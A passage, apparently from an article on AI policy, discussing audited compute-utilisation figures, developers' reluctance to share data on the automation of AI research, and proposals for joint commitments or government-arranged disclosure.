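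Audited figures for compute utilisation would help less, because they still measure an input. They might be easier to collect, since cloud companies already record usage for billing. An outside auditor could check how many chip-hours customers use, for what purpose and from which countries. Companies may be reluctant to be the first to share such figures. Sarma and colleagues expect AI developers to be similarly reluctant to share figures on the automation of AI research, because developers worry about competitors, regulators and their reputations. They suggest that developers make a joint commitment or that the government arrange the sharing. China's industry ministry could start by explaining what its 71.4% utilisation rate measures.
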